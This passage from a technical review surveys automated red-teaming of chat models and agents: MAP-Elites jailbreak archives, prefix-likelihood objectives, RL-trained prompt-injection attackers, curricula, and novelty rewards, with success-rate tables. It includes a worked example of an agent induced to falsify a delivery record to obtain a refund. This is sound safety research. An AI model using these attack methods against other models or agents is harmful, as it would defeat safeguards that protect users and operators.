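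Yadav recommends scoring each part of the grid separately. On the seven hand-written tasks that involved cancellation, the broken agent's pass rate was 43 points lower than the original agent's. When he ran these tasks three more times, the original agent passed three of 21 attempts and the broken one passed none, a difference of 14 points. Chance had exaggerated the effect of a real fault in the first run.

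The generated set detected only one fault, the constant transfers to a human. Variety seems to have helped, because a set of 30 ordinary scenarios missed the fault, while five of 20 randomly drawn sets of 30 that mixed all three kinds detected it. But the grid had no cell for this behaviour, because its descriptors came from the written policy. Yadav suggests adding descriptors based on what the agent does, such as which tools it calls and whether it transfers the customer, but he has not tested them.

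This study was small, with one run per scenario and the same model playing the agent, the customer and the judge. It also tested fixed sets of scenarios, so it doesn't show whether novelty-driven search would beat objective-driven search. A red-teamer could compare the two by planting several weaknesses in an agent, confirming that each has a working attack, and giving both methods the same number of queries. Unlike in an ordinary test, the red-teamer would know which of the planted weaknesses each method missed.

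Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many natural ones remain. Suppose a search finds six of ten planted faults and 12 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the search found about 60% of the natural faults too, so there are about 20 in total and it missed about eight. The true number is probably higher, because testers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and their searches are likely to be better at finding those.

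## Are jailbreak and agent-attack landscapes deceptive?

In the hard maze, following the objective led robots into dead ends. The published evidence on chat models gives little reason to think that attacks usually fail in the same way. It includes objectives that measure the wrong thing, targets that give every attempt the same score, and some signs of local optima, but no clear case of a sound objective leading a search away from failures. There is far less evidence on agents, but there are better reasons to expect deception there.

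### Mapping failures in three chat models

In their MAP-Elites study, Munshi and colleagues ran objective-driven attacks alongside an archive. The search began with 100 prompts, and a language model placed each prompt on a 25-by-25 grid of indirectness and claimed authority. The objective was the highest score that two judge models gave a response in any of ten harm categories.

Munshi and colleagues gave four other methods the same 15,000 queries per target:

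- Random search tries prompts without learning from earlier results.
- PAIR has an attacker model refine each prompt up to 20 times.
- TAP also refines prompts with an attacker model, but follows several branches and prunes the weaker ones.
- GCG adds a short string of tokens (words or parts of words) to a request, and changes it to make an agreeable opening to the response more likely.

The table shows the share of the grid that each method filled and the number of cells with a harm score above 0.5.

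| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63.0%, 370 harmful | 36.3%, 146 harmful | 72.3%, 0 harmful |
| PAIR | 61.4%, 291 harmful | 63.2%, 73 harmful | 58.6%, 0 harmful |
| TAP | 41.8%, 255 harmful | 25.6%, 68 harmful | 30.1%, 0 harmful |
| GCG | 7.2%, 173 harmful | 34.7%, 0 harmful | Not tested |
| Random search | 5.3%, 30 harmful | 0.8%, 3 harmful | 9.0%, 0 harmful |

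On Llama-3-8B, every method reached the maximum score of 1.00, including random search. A tester who wanted only one failure would have needed no guidance at all, so deception could hardly have mattered. (One of GCG's figures for this model must be wrong, because 7.2% of the grid is only 45 cells, too few to include 173 harmful ones.)

GPT-OSS-20B was a harder target, but PAIR and TAP both reached 1.00. They would have struggled to do so if the target's responses had led them away from failures. PAIR's lower count of harmful cells looks more like a result of narrowing than of deception, and MAP-Elites also benefited from edits designed for this grid. But PAIR and TAP both run many short searches from different starting points, so they might escape local optima that would stop a single long search.

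GCG is the exception, with a best score of 0.50 on GPT-OSS-20B compared with 0.97 for random search. A poor proxy is a more likely explanation than deception, although in the maze experiments an objective that did no better than random selection was a sign of deception. GCG normally optimises the likelihood of an agreeable opening, not the judge's rating of the whole response, so it could succeed by its own measure without producing anything harmful.

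That explanation depends on which version of GCG the researchers ran. In their results, they describe it as having access to the model's internals, but in their settings they also list a genetic algorithm that works without such access. If the genetic algorithm was optimizing for the judge's score, a poor proxy for harm would not explain its failure. It might have failed because adding strings of tokens was ineffective against this target.

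### A ceiling at exactly 0.50

No method scored above 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini. Munshi and colleagues take this as a sign of strong alignment, but the scoring method may also have contributed. Each judge voted safe or unsafe and gave a confidence score, and the settings give equal weight to the votes and the average probability. If neither judge votes "unsafe", the votes add nothing and the total can't exceed 0.50, so the ceiling may just reflect a lack of "unsafe" votes.

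The average of 0.47 is harder to explain. With no "unsafe" votes, the judges would have had to give an average probability of harm of about 94% to responses they had just labelled safe. They may instead have reported their confidence in their own verdicts. If so, a firm refusal labelled safe with 95% confidence would score about 0.48, while a borderline response labelled safe with 60% confidence would score 0.30. The search would then discard borderline responses in favour of firm refusals.

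The landscape would then be deceptive only because of a scoring mistake. But some harmless cells on GPT-OSS-20B scored close to zero, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Checking the judges' separate votes and confidence scores would show whether the explanation is right.

Scores on GPT-5-Mini varied little across most of the grid, so they gave a search little direction. Trying a wide variety of prompts was not enough, since MAP-Elites filled 452 cells without finding a harmful response. The model may resist this kind of single-message attack. On five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, MAP-Elites reached average peak scores of at least 0.97 with 3,000 queries, so the ceiling on GPT-5-Mini's scores was not a general limit of the method.

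The maps also differ between models, with a high plateau for Llama-3-8B and sharp peaks and deep valleys for GPT-OSS-20B. Munshi and colleagues suggest that small changes to a prompt can flip GPT-OSS-20B between safe and harmful responses. But each cell shows only its best prompt, and the prompts in neighbouring cells may be more than one edit apart. A map can therefore look smooth even when small edits change the results sharply, or look jagged because neighbouring cells hold unrelated prompts.

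### Rewarding the opening instead of the answer

The clearest evidence of a bad objective comes from attacks that try to make a model begin its response with an expected phrase, on the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to answer the harmful request. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by running GCG 800 times against four models and labelling the responses by hand.

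As the attacks got better at producing the phrase, the models refused outright less often. But the models also gave more responses that were incomplete, off-topic or unrealistic, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. The researchers then inserted the phrase at the start of the response, which gave the objective its best possible value. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate did not rise significantly. Optimizing this objective perfectly would therefore still have failed most of the time.

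The phrase was also unnecessarily hard to produce because it didn't match how some models normally write. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with openings that each model was already fairly likely to write and that tended to lead to complete answers. On Llama-3, this raised GCG's success rate from about 15% to at least 70%. The search method hadn't changed, so the original objective had caused much of the failure.

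Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, made a more direct comparison by running the same search on 100 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and changing only the score that guided it. One score measured the harmfulness of the whole response, using a small model they had trained to imitate three larger judges.

| Score guiding the search | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1% |
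| Share of the request's main words that appear in the response | 2% |
| Likelihood of an agreeable opening | 8% |
| Rated harmfulness of the whole response | 59% |

The harmfulness score was over seven times as successful as the likelihood score, even though it used only the target's responses and the likelihood score required access to the target's internal probabilities. False alarms by the automated judge are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Two people checked 200 responses that the attack drew from other models and counted 70.5% and 72.5% as successes, while the judge counted 71%.

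A smaller mistake in the objective also makes the search less effective. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their score with a toxicity classifier, the number of harmful cells fell from 370 to 288 on Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 on GPT-OSS-20B. They explain that the classifier detected openly hateful or violent language but often missed harmful content in a neutral or technical tone. MAP-Elites therefore kept worse prompts in some cells, even though its grid still encouraged variety.

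### When every attempt scores zero

An objective that measures success correctly can still give a search no guidance if every attempt fails. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained attacker models with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Each attack received a reward of 1 if the agent carried out the injected task and 0 otherwise. The training method compared several attacks on the same task and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If all the attacks failed, none scored above the average, so there was nothing to reinforce.

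If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attacks contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ.

With eight attacks per group and a 50% success rate, over 99% of groups are useful for training because they contain both successes and failures to compare. At a 1% success rate, about 8% of groups are useful, and at one success in 10,000, only 0.08% are. Groups in which every attack succeeds are also uninformative, because they contain no failures to compare with the successes.

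Yin and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter attacker model on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection tests on agents that handle shopping, GitHub projects and everyday tasks. Training the attacker directly against either GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra produced no successful attacks on the benchmark, even though the training method rewarded less predictable text when successes were rare. This shows that adding randomness may not be enough, but it doesn't rule out novelty search, because unpredictable wording is not the same as new behaviour.

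Their remedy was a curriculum that trains the attacker on easier targets first. The table shows the share of tests in which at least one of ten attacks worked.

| Targets used in training, in order | Success against GPT-5.6-Luna | Success against GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target being tested | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.4% | Not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna | 87.5% | Not reported |
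| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Terra | Not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

A curriculum works when each stage trains the attacker well enough to succeed at least occasionally against the next target. After training only on GPT-5-nano, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra. After further training on GPT-5.6-Luna, 1.9% of its attempts against Terra succeeded, with at least one success on about 11 of 180 tasks. Those few successes were enough for the final stage to raise its success rate to 45%.

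The 1,800 failures do not prove that success was impossible. If one attempt in 600 worked on average, 1,800 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time. Yin and colleagues conclude only that successes were too rare to learn from with their budget.

The GPT-4o-mini result is the closest these experiments come to showing a deceptive landscape. The attacker learned to beat that model, but mostly with blunt demands to abandon the user's task, which stronger models reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano learned a less confrontational approach, which later stages could build on. Raising the score on the weaker target may therefore have led the attacker towards the wrong family of attacks.

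But the attacker also failed without any training on GPT-4o-mini, so that training may have been useless rather than harmful. A better test would start with two copies of the attacker, one trained on GPT-4o-mini and one untrained, then train both on GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.6-Luna. If the copy trained on GPT-4o-mini took longer to succeed, training on the easy target would have moved it away from the attacks it needed.

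Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, made an intermediate target by training a copy of the real one on harmful responses to weaken it. They scored each attack 0 if it failed against both, 1 if it beat only the weakened copy, and 2 if it beat both. This gives a search some direction before it finds an attack that works on the real target.

In one comparison, adding this reward to ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate on all ten models. The rate rose from 6% to 25% on Gemma 2 2B but only slightly on Llama 3 8B. The attacks became more alike on seven of the models, so a better signal for success may also have narrowed the search.

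The copy must not be too weak. If it complies with every attack, they all get the same score again. Too much harmful training can also make the copy behave erratically, so success against it no longer predicts success against the target. To detect this, Liu and colleagues made a series of increasingly weak copies and looked for attacks that worked on one copy but failed on all the weaker ones. They chose the last copy before such reversals suddenly became more common. This choice worked best across the six targets they examined.

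A yes-or-no judge can make the landscape look flatter than it is. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, fixed different first tokens of a response and sampled many continuations from each. They found that a model whose response looked safe could also produce risky continuations. Two failed attacks could therefore get the same score even if one had brought the model much closer to a harmful answer. Measuring the difference takes many more samples and some control over how the response begins.

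None of these remedies needs a novelty reward. Curricula and weakened copies change the objective to give credit for near misses. Novelty could still help if a tester has no suitable easier target, because it pushes the search toward different candidates when every candidate scores zero. The search would need a descriptor that captures meaningful differences between refusals, or it could use up its budget on attacks that only fail in new ways.

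### Rugged landscapes and local optima

Direct measurements of ruggedness come from ordinary prompts rather than attacks. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used several search methods to improve the instructions given to a language model for three tasks. They then measured how quickly accuracy changed as prompts became less similar in meaning, using a statistic from geology called the semivariogram:

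γ(d) = [1 / (2|P_d|)] Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

Here P_d is the set of prompt pairs about a distance d apart, |P_d| is the number of those pairs, and aᵢ and aⱼ are the accuracies of the two prompts in a pair. On a smooth landscape, γ stays low until the prompts are quite different. Zhu and colleagues chose this measure because their search methods produced separate clusters of prompts with different average accuracies, which can distort the usual autocorrelation. They estimated a range a by fitting a curve in which the correlation between two prompts' accuracies is e^(−d/a).

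| Task | Prompts measured | Range | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Operating simulated apps | 58 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling financial terms | 96 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The same change in wording is therefore much riskier on some tasks than on others. But ruggedness did not determine which search method worked best. The formula and app tasks had almost the same range, yet a method that analysed errors with code did best on the formula task and a genetic algorithm did best on the app task, each by about one percentage point or less.

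These figures may not carry over to attacks. Each accuracy is an average over dozens or hundreds of examples, which smooths out individual failures, but an attack often has to work on one particular request. A safety-trained model may also switch abruptly from answering to refusing. On the other hand, the sample contained only prompts that had reached the top two in a search, so it provides little evidence about the poor prompts where most searches begin.

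Attacks on models that accept images give a more direct view of the landscape, though only for one kind of input. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) plots the landscapes of two objectives for the same kind of attack. The standard objective, which matches a response token by token, has large flat areas and many local minima. An objective based on the response's meaning has a smooth landscape that leads to a broad area of good solutions. Some ruggedness may therefore come from the objective rather than the target, though a two-dimensional plot can miss much of the landscape for an image with thousands of pixels.

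Text attacks also show signs of local optima. Wu and colleagues compared three simple search methods, using the same harmfulness score and about 1,000 queries per request. A hill climber succeeded on 21% of requests, while a beam search, which kept the ten best new prompts at each step, succeeded on 48%. A single line of improvement often stalled, while another that started from a slightly worse prompt kept improving.

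The third method, simulated annealing, succeeded on only 5%. It chose its next prompt partly at random and sometimes accepted a lower score, which ought to help in a deceptive landscape. Its failure is evidence against a simple trap that a search could escape by accepting a few lower scores. But the search had only 20 steps and one temperature schedule, so it might have moved too randomly at first and had too few steps left to improve.

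Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, found a similar benefit from splitting up a search. The usual version of GCG spent all 500 steps on one attack. Theirs made ten runs of 30 steps, picked the four most promising results and gave each another 50 steps, which also adds up to 500. Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three repeats.

Some of that gain came from a new rule for choosing between attacks rather than from breadth. Xiao and colleagues' rule gave more weight to the requests that were hardest to jailbreak. Using it only to choose which runs to continue gave 55.0%, and using it only to choose the final attack gave 65.2%. In a separate test, starting several runs generally did better than starting one. Together, these results suggest that local optima are an obstacle, but that a tester can get past many of them by spreading an objective-driven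 search more widely.

### Measuring deception directly

No published study appears to have measured fitness-distance correlation for attacks on language models or agents. Researchers do use it in other areas. For example, *A Syntactic Adaptive Problem Solver Learning Landscape Structures for Scheduling* (2022) combines it with two other landscape measures to analyse timetables for medical laboratories. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) studies automated software testing, which is closer to red teaming. It calculates six measures of ruggedness and flatness, but none of them shows whether higher scores lead towards a fault.

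The random scores in Wu and colleagues' experiment are the closest substitute for such a measurement, because they play the same role as random selection in the maze experiments. The harmfulness score did far better than the random scores, so it usually seems to have led towards failures, at least for this target and these edits.

The comparison exaggerates the score's value as a guide, because the search also uses the score to choose which attacks to keep. A search with random scores could have found a working attack and thrown it away. A fairer control would save every candidate and have a separate judge check them all afterwards. An average of 59% also doesn't rule out deception on the other 41% of requests, which could include the failures a tester most wants to find.

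A better experiment would start with a target whose weaknesses the tester already knew, preferably because the tester had planted them. The tester would:

1. Collect working attacks from several families and confirm each one by hand.
2. Make random edits to each working attack, using the same kinds of edits as the search, until it no longer worked and had become an ordinary prompt.
3. Score every version several times and record how many edits separate it from the nearest known working attack.
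4. Calculate the correlation between score and distance for each family, and plot the scores along each path.
5. Run an objective-driven search and a random-selection search from the same ordinary prompts, with the same edits and number of queries.

A correlation above the usual cut-off of 0.15 would suggest a misleading objective, but the tester also needs the plots to catch small drops like the one for agent X. The edit count is only an upper limit on the distance, since a shorter route to a working attack may exist. To see how much unknown attacks matter, the tester could leave some known attacks out of the calculation and check whether the results still hold.

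The comparison in step 5 would then show whether the measured problem affects a real search.

| Result of the objective-driven search | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It finds far more failures than random selection | The objective is a useful guide |
| It does no better, and nearly all scores are equal | The landscape is flat |
| It does no better, although its scores rise and the judge is accurate | The landscape is deceptive |
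| Its scores rise, but people find no real failures | The objective is misspecified |
| Results vary widely between starting points, and restarts help | The landscape has many local optima |

Repeating the experiment with larger edits would show whether the search gets stuck because of its objective or because its edits are too small. Adding a novelty search with the same budget would show whether novelty helps overcome a deceptive objective or only finds more kinds of attack.

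### Why agents may be different

Testers can often easily check whether an agent attack succeeded. For example, a shop's records show whether a refund went out, so an objective based on them is less likely to count an agreeable response as a real failure. But a yes-or-no check of the outcome also creates the flat landscape that Yin and colleagues encountered, and the problem may be worse when an attack requires several actions.

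Suppose an attack works only if the agent takes four actions in order, and each has a 10% chance of happening once the previous one has. The attack then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and only about 0.08% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. If the judge gave credit for the first action, 57% of groups would contain both an attempt that earned credit and one that did not, so the attacker would have something to learn from almost immediately.

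*TROJail* (2025) applies a similar idea to conversations with chat models, using process rewards, which score intermediate steps as well as the final result. But for an agent, the tester has to decide what counts as progress, and a reasonable guess could be misleading.

Suppose another support agent can issue a refund only if the shop's records list a parcel as lost. The judge gives one point when the agent opens a refund form, another when it fills in the amount and a third when it pays. A direct refund request quickly scores 2, but the agent then checks the delivery record and stops. Rewording the request never gets any further. In a different conversation, the agent is persuaded to change the delivery record to "lost", which scores 0 because it doesn't involve the form. But after that change, an ordinary refund request would score 3.

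An objective-driven search would keep the direct request and discard the conversation that leads to the refund. No single edit to the direct request improves its score, and the useful step in the conversation looks worthless until the agent takes the next one. The landscape is deceptive even though the judge correctly recognises a refund and each point of the score seems to represent progress.

Judging the harm of each action separately would not solve the problem. Correcting a delivery record and refunding a lost parcel are both normal parts of customer service. The harm comes from making a false correction and then using it to justify a refund. A judge that sees one action at a time may score each as harmless, while a judge that sees the whole sequence can recognise the failure only after it happens.

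An archive based on the state of the shop's records could keep the useful step. The false correction leaves the records in a state the search has not reached before, so the archive would store it despite its low score. The search could then return to that state and try different next messages, as Go-Explore does in video games.

The example shows that such a trap is possible, but not that real agents often contain one. Many agent attacks need only one injected message and one action, and the hardest part of those may be finding the first success. A tester could tell these cases apart by planting one-step and multi-step weaknesses in the same agent and comparing a search that rewards progress with one that rewards new states. If the search that rewards new states did better only on the multi-step weaknesses, that would be good evidence that the progress score was misleading.

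## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, with and without a novelty reward

Unlike hill climbing or a grid search, reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The model can then attack a new target without starting from scratch, but it may stop writing attacks that would have worked.

### How a success-only reward narrows an attacker

Tava trained an attacker with a common method called group-relative policy optimization. For each harmful request, the attacker writes a group of 16 attacks. An attack earns a reward r of 1 if the judge counts it as a success and 0 if not. Its advantage is

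A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose eight of the 16 attacks use false authority, which works 50% of the time against this target, and the other eight use disguised text, which works 10% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.3 on average, and the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.458. The two families have average advantages of

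- false authority: (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.458 ≈ +0.44
- disguised text: (0.1 − 0.3) / 0.458 ≈ −0.44.

Disguised text exposes a real weakness that a tester would want to know about, but training makes these attacks rarer because the method compares them with a family that works better. Once false authority makes up 90% of the attacks, the mean reward is 0.46 and the average advantage of disguised text drops to −0.72. Training then reduces the probability of each remaining disguised-text attack more strongly, although there are fewer of them.

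Two equally good families don't stay balanced either. If both work half the time, one might by chance succeed in five of eight attempts and the other in three of eight. Their average advantages are then +0.25 and −0.25, so training favours the first. A later group may reverse this, but nothing in the reward restores the balance, and a family that the attacker no longer writes can't earn any reward. The genetic algorithm described earlier settled on one of two equal peaks for much the same reason.

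Averaging over each family is a simplification. A disguised-text attack that succeeds still gets an advantage of about +1.5, so the attacker might learn to write better ones before the family disappears.

### Tava's three training runs

Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker three times against a smaller chat model. Each of the 12 rounds had two attacker updates and one update that taught the target to refuse attacks that had worked. After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests it had not trained on. Tava tried these attacks on the original target, before any refusal training, so that changes in the target would not affect the measured success rate.

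Retained diversity is Tava's measure of spread relative to the untrained attacker, so 1 means no loss.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt success, before and after training | 4%, 73% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 81% |
| Retained diversity early in training | 1.41 after one update | 1.66 after two updates | 1.01 at the start |
| Retained diversity after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
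| The same, for attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Largest family's share of successes at the end | 79% | 63% | 32% |

In two runs, diversity rose well above its starting value before falling. In run 1 it stayed above 1 for the first eight updates, so a tester who stopped then would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

The choice of when to stop training may also have exaggerated the final loss of diversity. Tava stopped after round 12, partly because of the budget, but decided this after seeing that diversity was clearly below the chosen threshold of 0.75 in all three runs. Run 1 had earlier recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. The evidence that diversity fell is therefore stronger than the evidence for how far it fell.

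The mix of attacks changed too. Tava automatically assigned each successful attack to one of seven families. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests for the same content in a different format fell from 53% to 16%.

Format changes and role play made up a smaller share of successes than before, but the number of successes in each rose because total successes grew from 541 to 5,616 over the same number of attacks. Successful format changes increased from about 290 to about 880, and successful role play from about 20 to about 120. Only authority claims, with about four early successes, nearly vanished. The attacker's methods had become less varied, but it still exposed almost every family of weakness it had exposed at the start, usually more often.

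The narrowing may have mattered more for the target's training. The target learned from at most 64 successful attacks in each round, so an attack family that made up 0.1% of the successes would usually be missing from the sample.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) relates this narrowing to a pattern in models trained to reason, which solve more problems than their untrained versions when given only a few attempts but fewer when given many. Tava's attackers did not show that reversal with up to eight attempts per request. Training raised their success rate within eight attempts from 15–23% to 100%.

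Every run used the success-only reward, so the experiment does not show whether a novelty reward would have prevented the loss of diversity. It also does not show whether training the target contributed, because no run kept the target fixed.

### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2024 that borrowed from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning. For a prompt x that draws a response y, their attacker maximises the average of

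R(y) − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)] − λ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

R is the judge's toxicity score. π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, and π₀(x) is the probability that the original, untrained model writes it. The second term penalises the attacker for moving away from the original model, which keeps its prompts readable. The third term rewards unpredictable writing. B₁ and B₂ are the novelty rewards, which are higher when a prompt shares fewer phrases with earlier prompts and is less similar to them in meaning.

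Only the last two terms, the novelty rewards, use a record of past prompts, and they are meant to shrink each time the attacker repeats itself. Otherwise, an attacker could write unpredictably and still return to the same prompts throughout training.

Staying close to the original model can also preserve variety, but it lowers the attacker's success rate. With only R and the β term, the best attacker writes each prompt x with probability proportional to π₀(x)e^(R/β), where R is the prompt's average score. In the earlier example, suppose the original model uses false authority (average reward 0.5) and disguised text (average reward 0.1) equally often. If β is 0.1, the best attacker uses false authority 55 times as often as disguised text and succeeds 49% of the time. If β is 1, it uses false authority only 1.5 times as often, and its success rate drops to 34%. Hong and colleagues found no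 value of β that gave both high toxicity and high variety.

Hong and colleagues trained a small attacker with 137 million parameters, running each method three times. Their baselines included ordinary reinforcement learning and a version that rewarded variety in the target's responses. When the target had to continue a movie review, the curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic responses as the other trained attackers but used more varied prompts. Against two instruction-following models, its prompts were more varied and also drew more toxic responses. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective prompts were harder to find on those models, so wider exploration helped. Raising the attacker's randomness increased the variety of prompts much less than the curiosity reward did.

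They also found 196 prompts that drew responses classified as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model, which had produced none in its developer's own test. But the examples in their main text look like bad answers wrongly classified as toxic. In one, the model says that college football is not a real or safe sport, and the classifier gives the reply a 51% chance of being toxic. In another, it says that a child cannot do anything for a parent, and the classifier gives that reply an 85% chance. The attacker may have been finding new ways to trigger classifier errors.

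All the diversity measures compared the text of the prompts. The study therefore shows that a novelty reward produces more varied text without making the attacks less successful, but not that the attacker found new kinds of failure.

### Treating success as a threshold

Hong and colleagues' attacker still earned more for a response rated 0.96 than for one rated 0.83, although a tester would usually want to know about both. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, turned the harm score into a requirement, which left the attacker free to maximise variety:

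maximise E[N(x)] subject to E[h(y)] ≥ d.

Here N combines the rewards for novelty and randomness with the penalty for moving away from the original model, h is the judge's harm score, and d is the threshold. Training gives more weight to harm when the average score is below d and less when it is above. Only the average has to reach d, so an attacker can make up for failed attacks with high-scoring ones.

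Zhao and colleagues also changed the novelty reward. Hong and colleagues had compared each prompt with the whole record of earlier prompts, which lets an attacker keep earning the reward by repeating an outlier. Suppose the record holds 1,000 prompts, and an unusual new prompt has a similarity of 0.1 to each. After the attacker has written it 16 times, its average similarity to the record is only (1,000 × 0.1 + 16) / 1,016, or about 0.11, so the novelty reward has barely changed.

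DiveR-CT measures a prompt's novelty by comparing it with its 16 nearest neighbours. Once there are 16 copies of a prompt, all of its neighbours are identical to it, so the average similarity is 1 and the prompt no longer counts as novel. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search uses the same idea in its nearest-neighbour score.

To compare the methods fairly, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the curiosity-driven attacker so that its success rate roughly matched that of their own method at three thresholds. Diversity here is the average distance between the embeddings of successful prompts.

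| Threshold d | Success, curiosity | Success, DiveR-CT | Diversity, curiosity | Diversity, DiveR-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.8% | 86.9% | 0.360 | 0.378 |
| 0.7 | 69.2% | 68.6% | 0.363 | 0.391 |
| 0.5 | 44.4% | 48.5% | 0.355 | 0.402 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 88.5% of the time with a diversity of only 0.031, so most of the improvement in diversity came from having any novelty reward. DiveR-CT added a small further gain at the highest threshold and larger gains at the lower ones. Much of this further gain seems to come from the nearest-neighbour change, which by itself raised the curiosity-driven attacker's diversity to 0.387 at a success rate of 48.1%.

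A second test suggests that the threshold also reduced false alarms. Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a classifier that was not used in training. The success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply. At similar training success rates, DiveR-CT did better on the new classifier than the curiosity-driven attacker did.

There is some evidence that DiveR-CT finds new kinds of failure. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a judge that covered more topics, DiveR-CT found attacks related to cybersecurity, while the other two methods did not. The paper gives examples of these attacks but doesn't report how many there were. The category appeared only after the change of judge, which shows how much the judge limits what a novelty reward can find. If a judge doesn't cover a topic, it rates responses on that topic as harmless, however new they are.

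DiveR-CT's prompts were also more useful for training. A small model that learned to refuse them became more resistant to three separate collections of attacks than models trained on the other methods' prompts. Mere rewordings of the same attacks would probably have helped less, but this test does not show which weaknesses the extra variety covered.

### Giving each attack its own goal

In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI divided the problem into two steps. First, a language model wrote many goals for the attacker or extracted them from existing data. Each goal came with its own yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the response urges the user to exercise. The attacker then learned to achieve these goals, making several attempts at each. It had access to its earlier attempts and received a higher reward when a new attempt differed from them.

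The reward for each attempt was a product:

reward = success × closeness to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

The closeness term applied only to the first attempt and kept the attacker near a sample attack written for that goal. These samples were already varied. The difference term applied to later attempts and equaled 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. In one version, the researchers removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that this term measured style.

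Multiplying the success and difference terms discourages the attacker from neglecting either one. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 on both, but a product of 0.09 instead of 0.25.

Beutel and colleagues tested jailbreaks on GPT-4 Turbo, training each attacker three times.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
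|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given an example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success reward only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, reward for difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, reward for different style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Separate goals therefore produced more variety than the curiosity reward, and rewarding difference increased variety further. But the harmful responses usually did not match the attacker's goal. The attacker with separate goals achieved its specific goal 15% of the time, and those also rewarded for difference did so only 3% of the time.

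The success term partly explains this. For jailbreaks, it averaged a score for the goal-specific question with a general harm score, so an attacker could earn half of the success term from any harmful response. Beutel and colleagues found that the attackers often pursued general harm and largely ignored the goal. Varied goals therefore do not guarantee varied failures when attackers can earn reward without achieving those goals.

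They removed that loophole in their second task, indirect prompt injection, where only the goal's own question counted. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time. The success rate was 32% after training with separate goals and 42% when difference also earned a reward. Overall diversity was 0.21 with goals alone and 0.20 with the extra reward, so most of the variety seems to have come from the goals.

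These injections produced different outcomes, such as an unwanted link, an image or a change of style, but the underlying weakness may have been the same each time, since the target was following instructions in text it should not have trusted. The difference reward also compared an attack only with earlier attempts at the same goal, so an attacker could use the same five tactics on every goal and still earn it.

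### From new wording to new strategies

Curiosity-driven red teaming has done less well in later comparisons. In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained an attacker for novelty first and toxicity second, then compared it with four earlier methods on a small Llama model. The curiosity-driven attacker drew the least toxic responses, averaging a score of 0.158, compared with 0.651 for ToxiPrompt and between 0.467 and 0.610 for the other methods. Only 34% of the word pairs in its prompts were distinct, compared with 95% for ToxiPrompt.

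Poor tuning may explain some of this. Hong and colleagues warned that the best novelty weight could depend on the model and task, and Zhao and colleagues saw the method's success rate fall sharply on safer targets when they used the default weight. Like the earlier studies, this study measured variety in the text and did not count kinds of failure.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports mixed results from adding a diversity term. In one setup, the term slightly reduced success on familiar tasks but improved success on unfamiliar ones and increased the variety of working attacks. When the researchers added it to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed, and they could not explain why.

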